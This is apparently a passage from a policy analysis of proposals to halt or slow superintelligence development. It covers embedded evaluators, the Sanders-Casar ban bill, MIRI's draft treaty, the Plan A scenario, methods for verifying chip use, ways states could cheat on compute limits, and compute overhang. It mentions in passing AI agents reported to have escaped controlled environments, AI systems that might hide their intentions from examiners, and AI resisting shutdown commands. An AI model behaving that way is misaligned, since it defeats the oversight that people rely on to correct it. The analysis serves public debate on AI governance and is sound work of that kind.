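Zvi supports these assessments but doubts they would have much effect. He asks who would audit them and who would decide what they must contain, and he thinks any company could write a report that met the rules without being honest. He says Anthropic already has one safety framework to satisfy a California law and a separate one that it treats as the real policy. Independent auditors could catch false statements but would have trouble noticing that a company had left out the most important question.

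The fourth option from Lifland and colleagues is to license risk directly. Independent assessors would estimate how dangerous each company's work was, and the government would set the maximum risk allowed. Unlike a compute limit, this would reward a company for switching to a safer but much less efficient algorithm. Lifland and colleagues think a good version would be ideal, but admit that the estimates would be subjective and that an incompetent or malicious government could misuse them.

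One example of a maximum is less than 1% existential risk per month. A company that stayed just under 1% for a year would create a total risk of about 11%. If five companies did so and their risks were independent, the total would be about 45%, so the government would also need a limit for the whole industry. It would need assessors who could tell a risk of 1% from one of 0.1%, although nobody has ever observed an existential catastrophe.

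### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with much the same access as its employees. They find out what is happening there so that regulators or the public can act on it, but they don't stop anything themselves. Amodei's proposed law would require every frontier company to admit them, in an arrangement modelled on bank supervision.

Evaluators could notice things that a test just before release would miss, such as a monitor that engineers had switched off to save money. They would also make most of the other instruments work better, because they could check how a company divided up its computing power or whether it was using a new model too early.

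Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised this kind of access, but Zvi says they haven't fully kept that promise. Companies want to protect their trade secrets, and he says they don't give evaluators everything an employee could see. For example, METR's November report on Anthropic found that progress had nearly doubled, but this is hard for outsiders to check because Anthropic withheld much of the evidence for commercial reasons, according to Diario TI.

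A law could give evaluators a right to see the evidence and a duty to keep it secret. It would also have to protect their independence, because evaluators whom the company chooses and can dismiss may hesitate to report something embarrassing. Bank supervisors avoid this problem because a bank can't dismiss them.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar announced their bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September as S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House. Besides the permanent ban and the temporary pause, the bill would create a licensing system to follow the pause.

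Sanders and Casar's definition of superintelligence changed between the two dates. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, first described a system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. In their later announcement, a system must exceed human performance across most domains, according to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. An AI that only equalled people at a wide range of office work could fall under the earlier definition but not the later one. Neither definition specifies whether the comparison is with an average person or with the best expert in each field.

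A system would also count as superintelligent if it could destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government. This part of the definition applies regardless of how well the system performs other tasks.

Casar also pointed to a further ban on "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call reports that these include a system's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive people, and modify its own functions. Read strictly, the ban on deception would cover most existing chatbots, since the skill needed to write a good thriller is enough to write a convincing lie. The department would have to decide how much and what kind of deception a model must be capable of before the ban applied.

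The pause would have no fixed end date. It would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was running and had issued rules and a process for reviewing models. Slow hiring at the department would prolong the pause, and a department that opposed the law could end it early by issuing weak rules.

The reach of a pause would also depend on which systems count as advanced. A pause starting at $10^{25}$ operations would stop developers from training any new model on the scale of GPT-4, which Epoch AI estimates took about $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations. That threshold is far below today's frontier, so it would cover many models that pose little new danger. Casar says the bill would not pause all AI systems, and that he is excited about medical breakthroughs.

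A board of experts would advise the department. The department would monitor frontier systems throughout their life cycle, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities such as resisting shutdown commands, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligent system. It would also work with the State Department on international agreements.

People who broke or evaded the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compare with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", meaning they would have to dissolve and permanently stop doing business (MeriTalk, *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, 2026).

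Some employees of companies the bill would restrict have endorsed it. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that people shouldn't be playing such games. But the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much weaker rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

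Bills that haven't passed lapse when a new Congress begins, so Sanders plans to reintroduce his in January. He could revise the definitions then.

### Can a statute define superintelligence?

In the 2025 debate that Shapira hosted, Dean Ball doubted that a law could define superintelligence without also banning useful systems. The bill's first definition illustrates his concern. A program could be better than any scientist at designing drugs, proving theorems and planning experiments, and do only what its users ask. It might meet the definition by exceeding human performance across most of the domains a court chose to test, and people would lose its discoveries if the law banned it.

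The same definition, which relies on general ability, can also be too narrow. A system that was brilliant at hacking, persuasion and running companies might be able to threaten a government even if it were worse than people at most other tasks.

Max Tegmark, who defended a ban in the debate, answered that the law should define unacceptable harms instead. For example, a legislature might forbid any system that could overthrow the government or help an amateur create a pandemic virus. The developer would have to show that its system couldn't do these things. Congress would not have to define intelligence, and the drug-designing program would be legal if its developer could show that it couldn't cause the forbidden harms.

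Tegmark's approach is a good answer to the problem of wording, and parts of the Sanders-Casar bill already follow it. But, like his comparison with nuclear reactors, it runs into the problem that there is no accepted test of whether an AI could overthrow a government. If the developer must prove that its system couldn't, a regulator might have to refuse every system powerful enough to raise the question, which would in practice bring back the broad ban that Ball objects to. If the government must prove the danger, some dangerous systems will get through. Still, Tegmark's approach could permit more systems as testing improved, without changing the definition.

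Ball proposed a law in *Be It Enacted*, a post in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, that avoids the problem by not restricting development. Companies that spend more than a certain amount each year on AI research would have to disclose how they test for and reduce frontier risks. Makers of widely used models would also have to publish a document on how those models should behave. Courts would deal with actual harm under existing common law, and states could not pass certain kinds of AI law for three years.

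Spending is easier to measure than intelligence, and a spending threshold exempts small companies automatically. Public disclosure could also help legislators write a better law later. But lawsuits come after the harm, so they are a weak protection against an irreversible failure.

### Who would write the rules?

Regulators who set thresholds or judge safety reports need technical knowledge, and many of the people who have it work for AI companies. The companies might therefore shape the rules to suit themselves, which economists call regulatory capture. A large company can also afford compliance staff that a small rival can't, so even strict rules may protect it from competition. Westover and Sheffield fear that Amodei's plan would let companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval".

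Anthropic's lobbying gives this worry some support. Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at LawAI, says the company has backed only one federal bill, an industry draft from October. According to Common Dreams, that draft would have overridden certain state laws and let the government block a dangerous model only if it posed imminent catastrophic harm. In his essay, Amodei instead asks for federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and for AI companies to remain liable when they cause harm by failing to take reasonable care. Bullock suggests writing the strong bill that Amodei describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it.

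Supporters of regulation can reply that companies have even more influence without a law, because then they write all the rules. Casar says relying on voluntary commitments based on companies' own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry". Amodei compares AI with aviation and medicines, where governments make safety rules compulsory. He would exempt smaller companies, so his law would impose no costs on a start-up until it reached the frontier.

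The exemption addresses the concern that regulation would shut out competitors, but not the concern that the rules would be too weak. Their strength depends more on the type of rule. A company can argue for months about whether a risk is acceptable, but it has less to argue about if the rule requires 70% of its computing power to serve customers. A legislature that distrusts the companies has a reason to start with crude rules that outsiders can check, even though better-designed ones might cost less.

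### The administration's position

The Trump administration has relied on voluntary measures. In June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, under which frontier developers can choose to share models with the government before public release, ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports. The White House accord in September went further by asking companies to accept internal controls and outside auditors, but nobody can enforce it in court.

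The administration also wants Congress to override state AI laws, which the White House called for in a four-page framework published in March. Chilson (2026) defends the framework in *Four Pages That Could Reshape American AI Policy*, arguing that companies would find it impossible to comply with a patchwork of new state laws. He says that states could still enforce general laws, such as those on fraud, against AI companies. Amodei, by contrast, argues in his essay that the situation is too urgent to stop states from going further. If Congress overrode state laws without adding strong federal duties, companies would face less regulation than they do now.

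Trump's objections go beyond the details of any bill. In September he told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and said "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call. Some members of his party are more worried. ExecutiveGov reports that a bipartisan group of ten House members asked their leaders in September to speed up AI oversight bills after AI agents escaped from controlled environments.

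If Congress passed a binding limit, Trump could veto it. Until his term ends in January 2029, a federal slowdown would need either Trump to change his mind or two-thirds of both chambers to override him.

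## How an international halt could be checked

Even if Congress made every American company halt, the halt would not last long unless China stopped too, and each government would want proof that the other had stopped. Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping to an agreed limit. Done well, it could supply the trust that the stag hunt requires and so help a halt last. But bad verification might be worse than none if it reassured one country while the other raced in secret.

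### Why inspectors would count chips

Checking a halt would depend on tracking the chips used to train frontier models. A developer currently needs thousands of these specialised chips, and very few firms can make them. Nvidia designs most of them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print them. Two or three firms dominate the fast memory the chips need. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, conclude that inspectors could follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. China has begun to produce its own AI chips, so inspectors would need access to factories there too.

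Large data centres are also hard to hide. An H100 chip draws 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before cooling. Satellites can detect the transmission lines, substations and waste heat. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a data centre with as few as 10,000 H100s.

### The MIRI draft agreement

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote a complete draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. MIRI is a nonprofit that considers a long halt the only acceptable response to the risk of extinction. The treaty would ban any training run of more than $10^{24}$ operations, about a twentieth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. The limit is low because nobody knows at what scale a model becomes dangerous.

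A developer training a model with between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ operations would have to let officials examine its code and data, use only approved techniques, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller training runs would need no permission. Companies could keep running their existing models but could not train them further with more than $10^{23}$ operations.

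To check a halt, each country would first declare every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners would keep their chips but house them in buildings open to inspectors. Officials would compare the declarations with sales records, electricity use and satellite images, and interview the people who build and maintain data centres. They would also have to trace smuggled chips. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

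How quickly inspectors must find a cluster depends on how fast it could break the limit. Scher and colleagues assume that each H100 performs about $10^{15}$ useful operations a second, so *n* chips need this long for a run of *C* operations:

$$\text{time in seconds} = \frac{C}{n \times 10^{15}}$$

For each cluster size, the table compares how long a run of $10^{24}$ operations would take with the date by which Scher and colleagues want officials to have found clusters of that size.

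| Size of cluster, in H100s | Time to reach the limit | Target date for finding it |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

Officials would find clusters of most sizes at about the time those clusters could finish a forbidden training run begun on the agreement's first day. The biggest data centres could finish one before officials found them, so governments would have to know where they were before the agreement began. The timetable also conflicts with the treaty's text, which gives countries only 120 days to declare every cluster above the 16-chip limit.

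The next step is to find out what the chips are doing. With current methods, chips exchange far more data when they train a model than when they run a finished one, so the coalition could connect them with cables too slow for large training runs. Inspectors could also install cameras, measure power use, and repeat some of an operator's declared jobs to check that the results match. If they still couldn't be sure what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

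A country that suspected a hidden site in another country could request a challenge inspection. The host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours and accept up to 20 such visits a year. But the coalition's Executive Council would have to approve each visit by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. Scher and colleagues modelled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote to stop it.

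The draft also restricts research, because better algorithms would weaken the limit on training. The restrictions cover research on more efficient ways to train general-purpose models, ways to spread training over many sites, and better AI chips. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery, could continue. Each country would set up an agency to punish violations. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track their employment and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues consider this feasible because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have basic technical knowledge.

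A country accused of a breach would have five days to explain itself. If the other members weren't satisfied, they could impose sanctions, and as a last resort any member could sabotage the project, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. The others would promise not to retaliate against a justified attack. Scher and colleagues cite attacks on weapons programmes in Iraq and Iran as precedents, but neither country had nuclear weapons. It is much harder to believe that the United States would bomb a data centre in China, or that China would accept it. Between these two main members, the threat of restarting the race would probably matter more than the threat of force.

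Scher and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it then, though they saw no political will to do so. They warned that progress in AI could make the agreement less effective.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026) describes a shorter delay. Its authors present it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040, when companies would otherwise have built it in 2030. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the six authors, who include the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, think people can slow superintelligence but not prevent it.

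Plan A begins with a pause and then becomes a slowdown. In *Executive summary*, the blogger hardlyworking1 writes that both countries first declare their computing infrastructure and stop all new training runs while they negotiate. Training then resumes under a joint system called "Total Research Transparency", in which frontier companies must publish their algorithms.

*Introducing Plan A* explains how the checks would work. It is an Astral Codex Ten blog post by Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the plan's writing. The two governments would take joint control of the supply of new chips and use customer records to find the old ones. They would move the chips to licensed data centres called "whitesites", where each side's auditors could see what the other was doing. The project estimates that the governments could find 98.5% of existing chips.

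From the early 2030s, companies train better models in these data centres, up to a capability limit that both governments raise at the same time. In the mid-2030s they stop at AI that matches the most gifted people. They keep it in secure buildings, have other AIs and people monitor it, and put huge numbers of copies to work on alignment. Once the two governments are confident that the AI is aligned, in about 2040, they let it advance to superintelligence.

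The agreement is reached in the late 2020s, after several alarming incidents. American officials believe they are losing control of AI but fear China would take the lead if they slowed down alone, so the president proposes a joint system. China accepts because it has similar worries about disruption and extinction, and because it is behind and would benefit from a system that keeps the two countries level.

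An enforced tie would also end the United States' lead, so the American decision needs more explaining than the Chinese one. The scenario simply assumes that American leaders choose wisely. The Chinese motive is uncertain too. If Chinese leaders believe they can catch up, as Chris McGuire thinks, they have less reason to want a tie.

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that no president could impose such a deal quickly. Private companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls legislation and spending, and courts would hear property claims. Scher and colleagues suggest that the government could use its power to take private property for public purposes, but Congress would have to fund the compensation owed to the owners.

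Another critical essay, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, complains that the plan explains in detail how governments would see what every chip was doing but has no procedure for making decisions. That is a serious gap because the plan allows its limit on AI development to change. If American officials judged a stronger model safe and Chinese officials didn't, they could have perfect information about each other's data centres and still have no agreed way to decide whether to raise the limit.

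### Which methods work today

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, assesses six ways to check large AI projects. Three rely on people and three on technology. The assessment draws on earlier research and 18 interviews with experts.

| Method | How it would work | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report hidden chips or forbidden training | Usable now, but depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
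| Interviews | Inspectors look for contradictions in what staff tell them | Usable now, but some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted messages | Usable now, but other countries may be unable to confirm the findings |
| Security features in chips | Chips keep a record of what they run | Needs development, and owners may have to replace insecure chips |
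| Network taps | Devices intercept the data that chips send each other | Needs development, though some versions could fit existing chips |
| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors check that declared jobs account for all the computing done | Needs development, plus separate computers that both sides trust |

The last method works like a financial audit. Suppose a data centre's power use implies 100 units of computing in a month, and its operator declares jobs that account for 90. Inspectors would rerun parts of those jobs to confirm they were real, then ask about the undeclared 10. But nobody can yet estimate a cluster's computing precisely enough from its power use, and an operator might invent jobs to disguise forbidden ones.

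Baker and colleagues believe that each method could eventually provide meaningful evidence on its own, so a state would have to defeat several at once to cheat. But they expect that states could evade the three technological methods until researchers make substantial progress.

Estimates of how long that would take vary. A 2024 report by Aarne, Fist and Withers gave two to five years for controls inside chips that could withstand a competent state cheating in secret, though less secure versions might be ready within months. Scher and colleagues apply the two to five years from late 2025, because they knew of no significant progress by then. They add one or two years to fit the controls to existing chips, for a total of three to seven years. Astral Codex Ten gives one to two years for the technology in Plan A. The two estimates may be compatible, because auditors would still visit the whitesites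 under Plan A, while Scher and colleagues' estimate is for chips that governments could monitor from a distance.

A halt that began next year would therefore have to rely on foreign inspectors at the most sensitive data centres in both countries. An inspector who can examine everything can also steal a model, so Baker and colleagues put heavy emphasis on devices that check a computation without revealing it.

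### Ways to cheat

Scher and colleagues think finding 10,000 chips hidden in one place would be fairly easy. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect detection to become quite difficult below 100. A government could help hide chips on its own territory, perhaps at a military base, but the builders, technicians and researchers would have to keep the secret.

Plan A allows for the possibility that each side might hide 1.5% of its chips. If China had the equivalent of a million H100s (an invented figure), it could hide the equivalent of 15,000. Those chips could perform $10^{24}$ operations in less than a day and almost $5 \times 10^{26}$ in a year, more than 20 times the estimated training compute of GPT-4. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project with the hidden 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach a self-improvement takeoff. The plan's safety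 depends on that calculation.

**Many small sites.** A government could also spread a training run over clusters too small to need declaring. A hundred clusters of 16 H100s would have cost about $50 million in 2025. With perfect coordination, they could perform $10^{24}$ operations in a week. Slow connections might make them a tenth as efficient, but they would still finish in about ten weeks.

The MIRI draft would make this illegal by treating connected clusters as one and by banning research into spreading training over many sites. Detecting it would be harder, though inspectors might notice heavy data traffic between the sites or someone buying 1,600 chips. The method is less useful for training a very large model. Even with perfect connections, those chips would take almost two years to perform $10^{26}$ operations, which is five times the estimate for the number used to train GPT-4.

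**Better algorithms.** Over a longer period, the greatest difficulty is that training becomes more efficient, which weakens any compute limit. If efficiency triples each year, a model that needs $10^{24}$ operations today would need about $1.2 \times 10^{22}$ in four years, and a single undeclared cluster of 16 H100s could train it in nine days. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed about sevenfold on its own. A few researchers with ordinary computers might find the next such improvement, and Scher and colleagues concede that inspectors could miss a group that small.

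This is why the MIRI draft restricts research. Plan A also tries to slow progress in algorithms but requires companies to publish their discoveries. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader argued that this would spread the discoveries that make chip limits useless, and that governments should punish researchers for sharing them. One of the scenario's authors replied that such a ban would have some benefits but would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another commenter pointed out that secrecy wouldn't protect the deal if both governments knew of an extremely efficient algorithm, since each could run it on hidden chips.

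Restricting research would also be much more intrusive than tracking chips. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* replies to critics who called Plan A's chip controls Orwellian. The charge seems exaggerated for a rule about clusters that cost as much as a house. It is a fairer criticism of the MIRI draft, under which officials would monitor where researchers worked and question them about their ideas.

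**Existing models.** Inspectors can check whether chips are training a new model more easily than they can check what an existing one is being used for. Scher and colleagues could largely set this problem aside because, in August 2025, existing models didn't seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. Claude now does a growing share of Anthropic's research, which suggests that this has changed. If governments froze training now, a cheat could use existing models to develop better algorithms while the chips appeared to be doing permitted work. Inspectors would have to monitor what people used the models for, which Scher and colleagues expect to become harder and more expensive as models improve.

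### What nuclear inspection can teach

Almost every part of the MIRI draft has a precedent in arms control. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities with over 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation detectors and other sensors, and 23,000 seals. A 1987 missile treaty let American and Soviet inspectors watch the gates of each other's former missile factories for 13 years. There is also a precedent for including Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips. Taiwan is outside the main nuclear treaty but admits the agency's inspectors under a separate arrangement that includes the United States.

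Scher and colleagues say these examples show that governments can accept such measures, but not that the measures would work for AI. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea left the treaty and built them too. The world has survived those failures, but MIRI believes it would not survive a single failure to stop superintelligence.

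The materials for AI and nuclear weapons also differ. The computing power needed for a given AI capability falls threefold a year, and an AI model can be copied onto a memory stick, while neither is true of the uranium in a bomb. A chip's capabilities are also hard to judge from the outside. Chips are easier to control in one respect, because they typically last only a few years, while plutonium keeps for thousands. A country with a secret stock of chips would have to keep replacing them from factories under inspection.

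Past arms control treaties also give some idea of how long an agreement might last. Astral Codex Ten notes that the START treaties on long-range nuclear weapons survived for decades, but Russia suspended its participation in the last one in 2023 and it expired in 2026. This is one reason Plan A aims for 2040 rather than a much later date.

### The British proposal for the G20

Andy Burnham's promised "Manchester Compact" would go through the G20, which includes both the United States and China. Its aim of permanent human control is a principle rather than a halt. Inspectors could check it only if the compact also included something measurable, such as a limit on training.

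The G20 already has a different AI compact, *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), but it has little to do with safety. It is dated 2 September and covers industrial growth, small businesses and workers' skills, and companies and research institutions support its aims voluntarily. In the same week, all the G20's members backed an American preference for existing regulators over new AI bodies, according to TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026). Both designs for a halt would need new bodies or inspection powers, so Burnham would have to persuade those governments to go well beyond what they agreed in September.

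At home, his own government declined in September to support a bill from the MP Alex Sobel to ban the development of superintelligence (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). The bill would also have committed Britain to seeking a worldwide ban, according to PoliticsHome.

Britain could contribute verification technology instead. In *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, tomsmilton suggests that the AI Security Institute should join existing verification projects and then start its own. The writer runs a Sheffield company that develops this technology, and discloses that interest. Baker and colleagues, who have no such company, also call for more funding, pilot programmes and attempts to break the proposed systems before governments depend on them.

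## How a halt ends and what happens if it does not

A government that halts AI development also has to decide when to let it resume. If it lifts the halt carelessly, capabilities could jump within months, but waiting for a condition that nobody can meet would make the halt permanent.

### The compute overhang

While a rule against training larger models is in force, factories can still make chips and researchers can still have ideas. The buildup that can result is called a compute overhang, and it happens in four steps.

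1. The halt begins, and the best model stays as capable as it was.
2. Factories keep making chips, and AI companies keep buying them to serve customers with existing models.
3. Researchers keep finding ways to train models with less computing power, testing their ideas on small models.
4. The halt ends, and a company puts all the new chips and ideas into one training run.

Suppose that the computing power available for the largest run doubles every year and that algorithmic efficiency triples. Effective compute, which is the two multiplied together, then grows sixfold a year. Without a halt, a developer that trains one large model a year moves up in steps of six. After a two-year halt, its first run is 36 times as large as its last one. More generally, if computing power grows by a factor of *h* a year and efficiency by a factor of *a*, a halt of *T* years leads to a jump of

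$$J = (h \times a)^{T}$$

The developer ends up where it would have been without the halt. People have had two years to prepare, but they have missed the chance to study the model in between. That matters to anyone who, like Belrose, hopes to use well-tested AI from each generation to align the next. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 65 times as many operations as training GPT-3, and GPT-4 also had better algorithms, so a 36-fold jump would be large but not unprecedented.

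The real jump could be smaller, because some ideas can only be shown to work in large experiments, and companies might buy fewer chips if they couldn't train with them. It could also be larger if existing models speed up the search for better algorithms.

Governments can make the jump smaller by slowing what accumulates during a halt. The table shows a two-year halt under four sets of rules. In the table, slower research means efficiency grows 1.5-fold a year instead of threefold.

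| During the halt | Growth in computing power | Growth in efficiency | Size of the first jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and research continue as before | 4-fold | 9-fold | 36-fold |
| The supply of chips stops growing | None | 9-fold | 9-fold |
| Research slows | 4-fold | 2.25-fold | 9-fold |
| Both | None | 2.25-fold | 2.25-fold |

Sanders has already proposed to restrict the supply of computing power. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which he introduced in March, would ban the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from the dangers of AI. According to an accompanying summary, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), the moratorium would also apply to upgrades. It would cover sites that develop or run AI at scale, and any site that draws more than 20 megawatts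 and uses high-performance racks or liquid cooling. Twenty megawatts can power about 28,000 H100 chips, not counting the power needed for cooling. The bill would not stop anyone from training a model in an existing data centre. But combined with a pause on training, it would leave American companies with fewer new chips to use when the pause ended.

Governments can also lift the limit in steps. Suppose they allow a sixfold increase in effective compute as soon as the two-year halt ends, and another every four months. Developers would catch up with their old path in eight months, in three jumps of at most sixfold. If governments allowed only one sixfold increase a year, the jumps would be as small and as far apart as before the halt, and developers would stay a year behind permanently. Inspectors would have to keep working throughout, and regulators would have to estimate how much algorithms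 had improved.

The overhang is therefore a strong objection to a halt that restricts only training and ends all at once, but a weak one to a slowdown that keeps models improving in small steps. A permanent ban never ends, so no training run follows it, but anyone who broke it could still use the accumulated chips and ideas.

### What a rule for resuming must specify

A complete rule has to specify what starts the halt, what evidence would end it, who judges that evidence, and what happens if the evidence never comes. These details let people dispute specific parts of the rule. As an invented example, a pause might begin when a model can carry out most AI research without help, and end when outside testers can find 99 out of 100 faults that other researchers have deliberately trained into a model. An independent agency would run the test. If nobody passed it within two years, the pause would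 lapse unless the legislature voted to renew it.

The 2025 statement from the Future of Life Institute is much less specific. Its proposed ban would end only once most scientists agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and kept under control, and the public firmly supported building it. The statement doesn't say how much agreement or support would be enough, or who would decide. Because both conditions must be met, either scientists or the public could keep the ban in place after the other group was ready to lift it.

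Max Tegmark filled some of these gaps in the debate that Shapira hosted. He would have companies measure a system's benefits and harms, as drug companies do in clinical trials, and let independent experts with no money at stake decide whether the benefits were greater. Dean Ball replied that aviation regulators check many narrow claims, such as whether the metal in a turbine meets a technical standard, rather than asking a manufacturer to prove that a plane won't crash. He doubted that anyone could write a comparable list for a system that can do almost anything. He also expected other interests to add conditions, such as that a model must not cause job losses, so that an approval process created to prevent extinction could block useful systems for unrelated reasons.

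Sanders and Casar's bill sets an easier condition for ending its pause on advanced AI, since officials could set up the new department and issue its rules without any advance in safety research. The department would then have to make the harder judgment of whether a particular model is safe enough to deploy.

The bill's ban on superintelligence has no such condition. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office called the ban permanent in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Legally, this means the ban has no expiry date, though a later Congress could still repeal it. Some supporters of the bill may not want a permanent ban. The Los Angeles Times reported that Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, endorsed a ban as a positive change "for the foreseeable future". Sanders's data-centre bill from March quotes the 2025 statement,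 including its two conditions for lifting the prohibition.

In its June post, Anthropic listed the questions that a credible pause would have to answer but didn't answer them. In *Anthropic’s call for AI development pause deserves attention. It also raises questions*, Hahn, a professor at the National University of Singapore, asks what alignment research would have to achieve before development resumed, and how well people would need to understand the inside of a model. He also asks which institutions would have to exist first, and who would verify them. Without answers, he argues, a pause is "merely a deferral". Hahn slightly overstates Anthropic's position by describing it as a call for a worldwide pause. The company wanted the world to have the option of one, and expected to join if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Even an option to pause is hard to use without exit criteria,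 because a company or country can't tell how long it would be agreeing to stop.

| Proposal | What would end the restriction | Who would judge | If that never happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 statement | Scientific consensus and public support | Not stated | The ban continues |
| Sanders and Casar's pause | A working regulator with rules and model reviews | Not stated in the sponsors' summary | The pause continues |
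| Sanders and Casar's ban | No stated condition | A later Congress could repeal it | The ban continues |
| Data-centre moratorium | A law protecting the public from AI | Congress | The moratorium continues |
| Anthropic's optional pause | Left open | Left open | Left open |

Apart from Anthropic's, all these restrictions continue by default. That favours people who want a long halt, since they only have to prevent agreement to lift the restrictions, whereas a fixed end date favours developers, who only have to wait. The 2023 open letter asked for a halt of at least six months, with no end date. A halt that lapses unless legislators renew it forces them to look at the evidence again, though they might renew it out of habit or let it lapse because a rival was catching up.

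### Could a pause become indefinite?

Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, argued in 2023 that people who asked for a temporary pause might get an indefinite one. He estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would restrict advanced AI with no fixed end date and delay its spread by more than ten years. He said this could happen if governments wrote an indefinite ban into law, kept extending a temporary pause, or regulated so strictly that nobody could build anything.

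His example of an extended pause is Germany, which ordered a three-month shutdown of its oldest reactors after the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011. Those reactors never restarted, and Germany closed its last reactors in 2023. The example shows that a short halt can outlast its stated term, but Germany already had a strong anti-nuclear movement and had passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power. The moratorium may have been a step towards something many Germans already wanted.

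Barnett expected the same with AI for two reasons. First, nobody knows how to prove that an AI system is safe, particularly if it might hide its intentions from the people who examine it. He doubted that developers could meet such a standard in decades, let alone six months. Second, he thought the compute overhang would make governments afraid to end a pause, because they could see that a jump in capabilities would follow and that it would grow the longer they waited.

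His argument about enforcement starts from the falling cost of training. The price of computing has halved roughly every two to three years since 1945. If a worldwide ban made chips 11 times as expensive, falling prices would cancel the increase in about seven to ten years. Better algorithms would cut the cost further. The table shows what it would cost in later years to train a system that costs $1 billion to train today, if the price of computing halved every two and a half years.

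| Length of halt | Efficiency triples each year | Efficiency grows 1.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | $64 million | $255 million |
| 5 years | $1 million | $33 million |
| 10 years | $1,100 | $1.1 million |

Enforcing a two-year halt would require monitoring companies and governments, but after ten years of fast progress it could require monitoring anyone with $1,100. To prevent that, governments would have to stop people from discovering and sharing better algorithms, which Barnett described as policing what most people consider free speech. He also thought countries would want to cheat for the same reason some become tax havens, though the rewards would be far greater. He concluded that a halt lasting more than a few decades would plausibly need a world government with the powers of a police state. The distrust and habits formed under such a government might outlast the halt.

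Barnett didn't accuse supporters of a pause of wanting this, and he was unsure whether a brief pause would be good or bad. He said he would accept even a global police state if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent. But he thought the arguments for catastrophe were abstract and had little support from the behaviour of real systems. The incidents of 2026 have weakened that part of his case, though they don't show that a catastrophe is imminent.

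One reader replied that people and governments would give up a pause long before they accepted totalitarianism. Barnett answered that this objection fits his argument, which can also be read as a claim that an indefinite pause isn't feasible. But what a pause's supporters should worry about depends on the reading. If the pause would probably collapse, they should worry about the overhang and who has prepared to restart first, whereas if it would probably lead to a police state, the concern is the powers they are creating.

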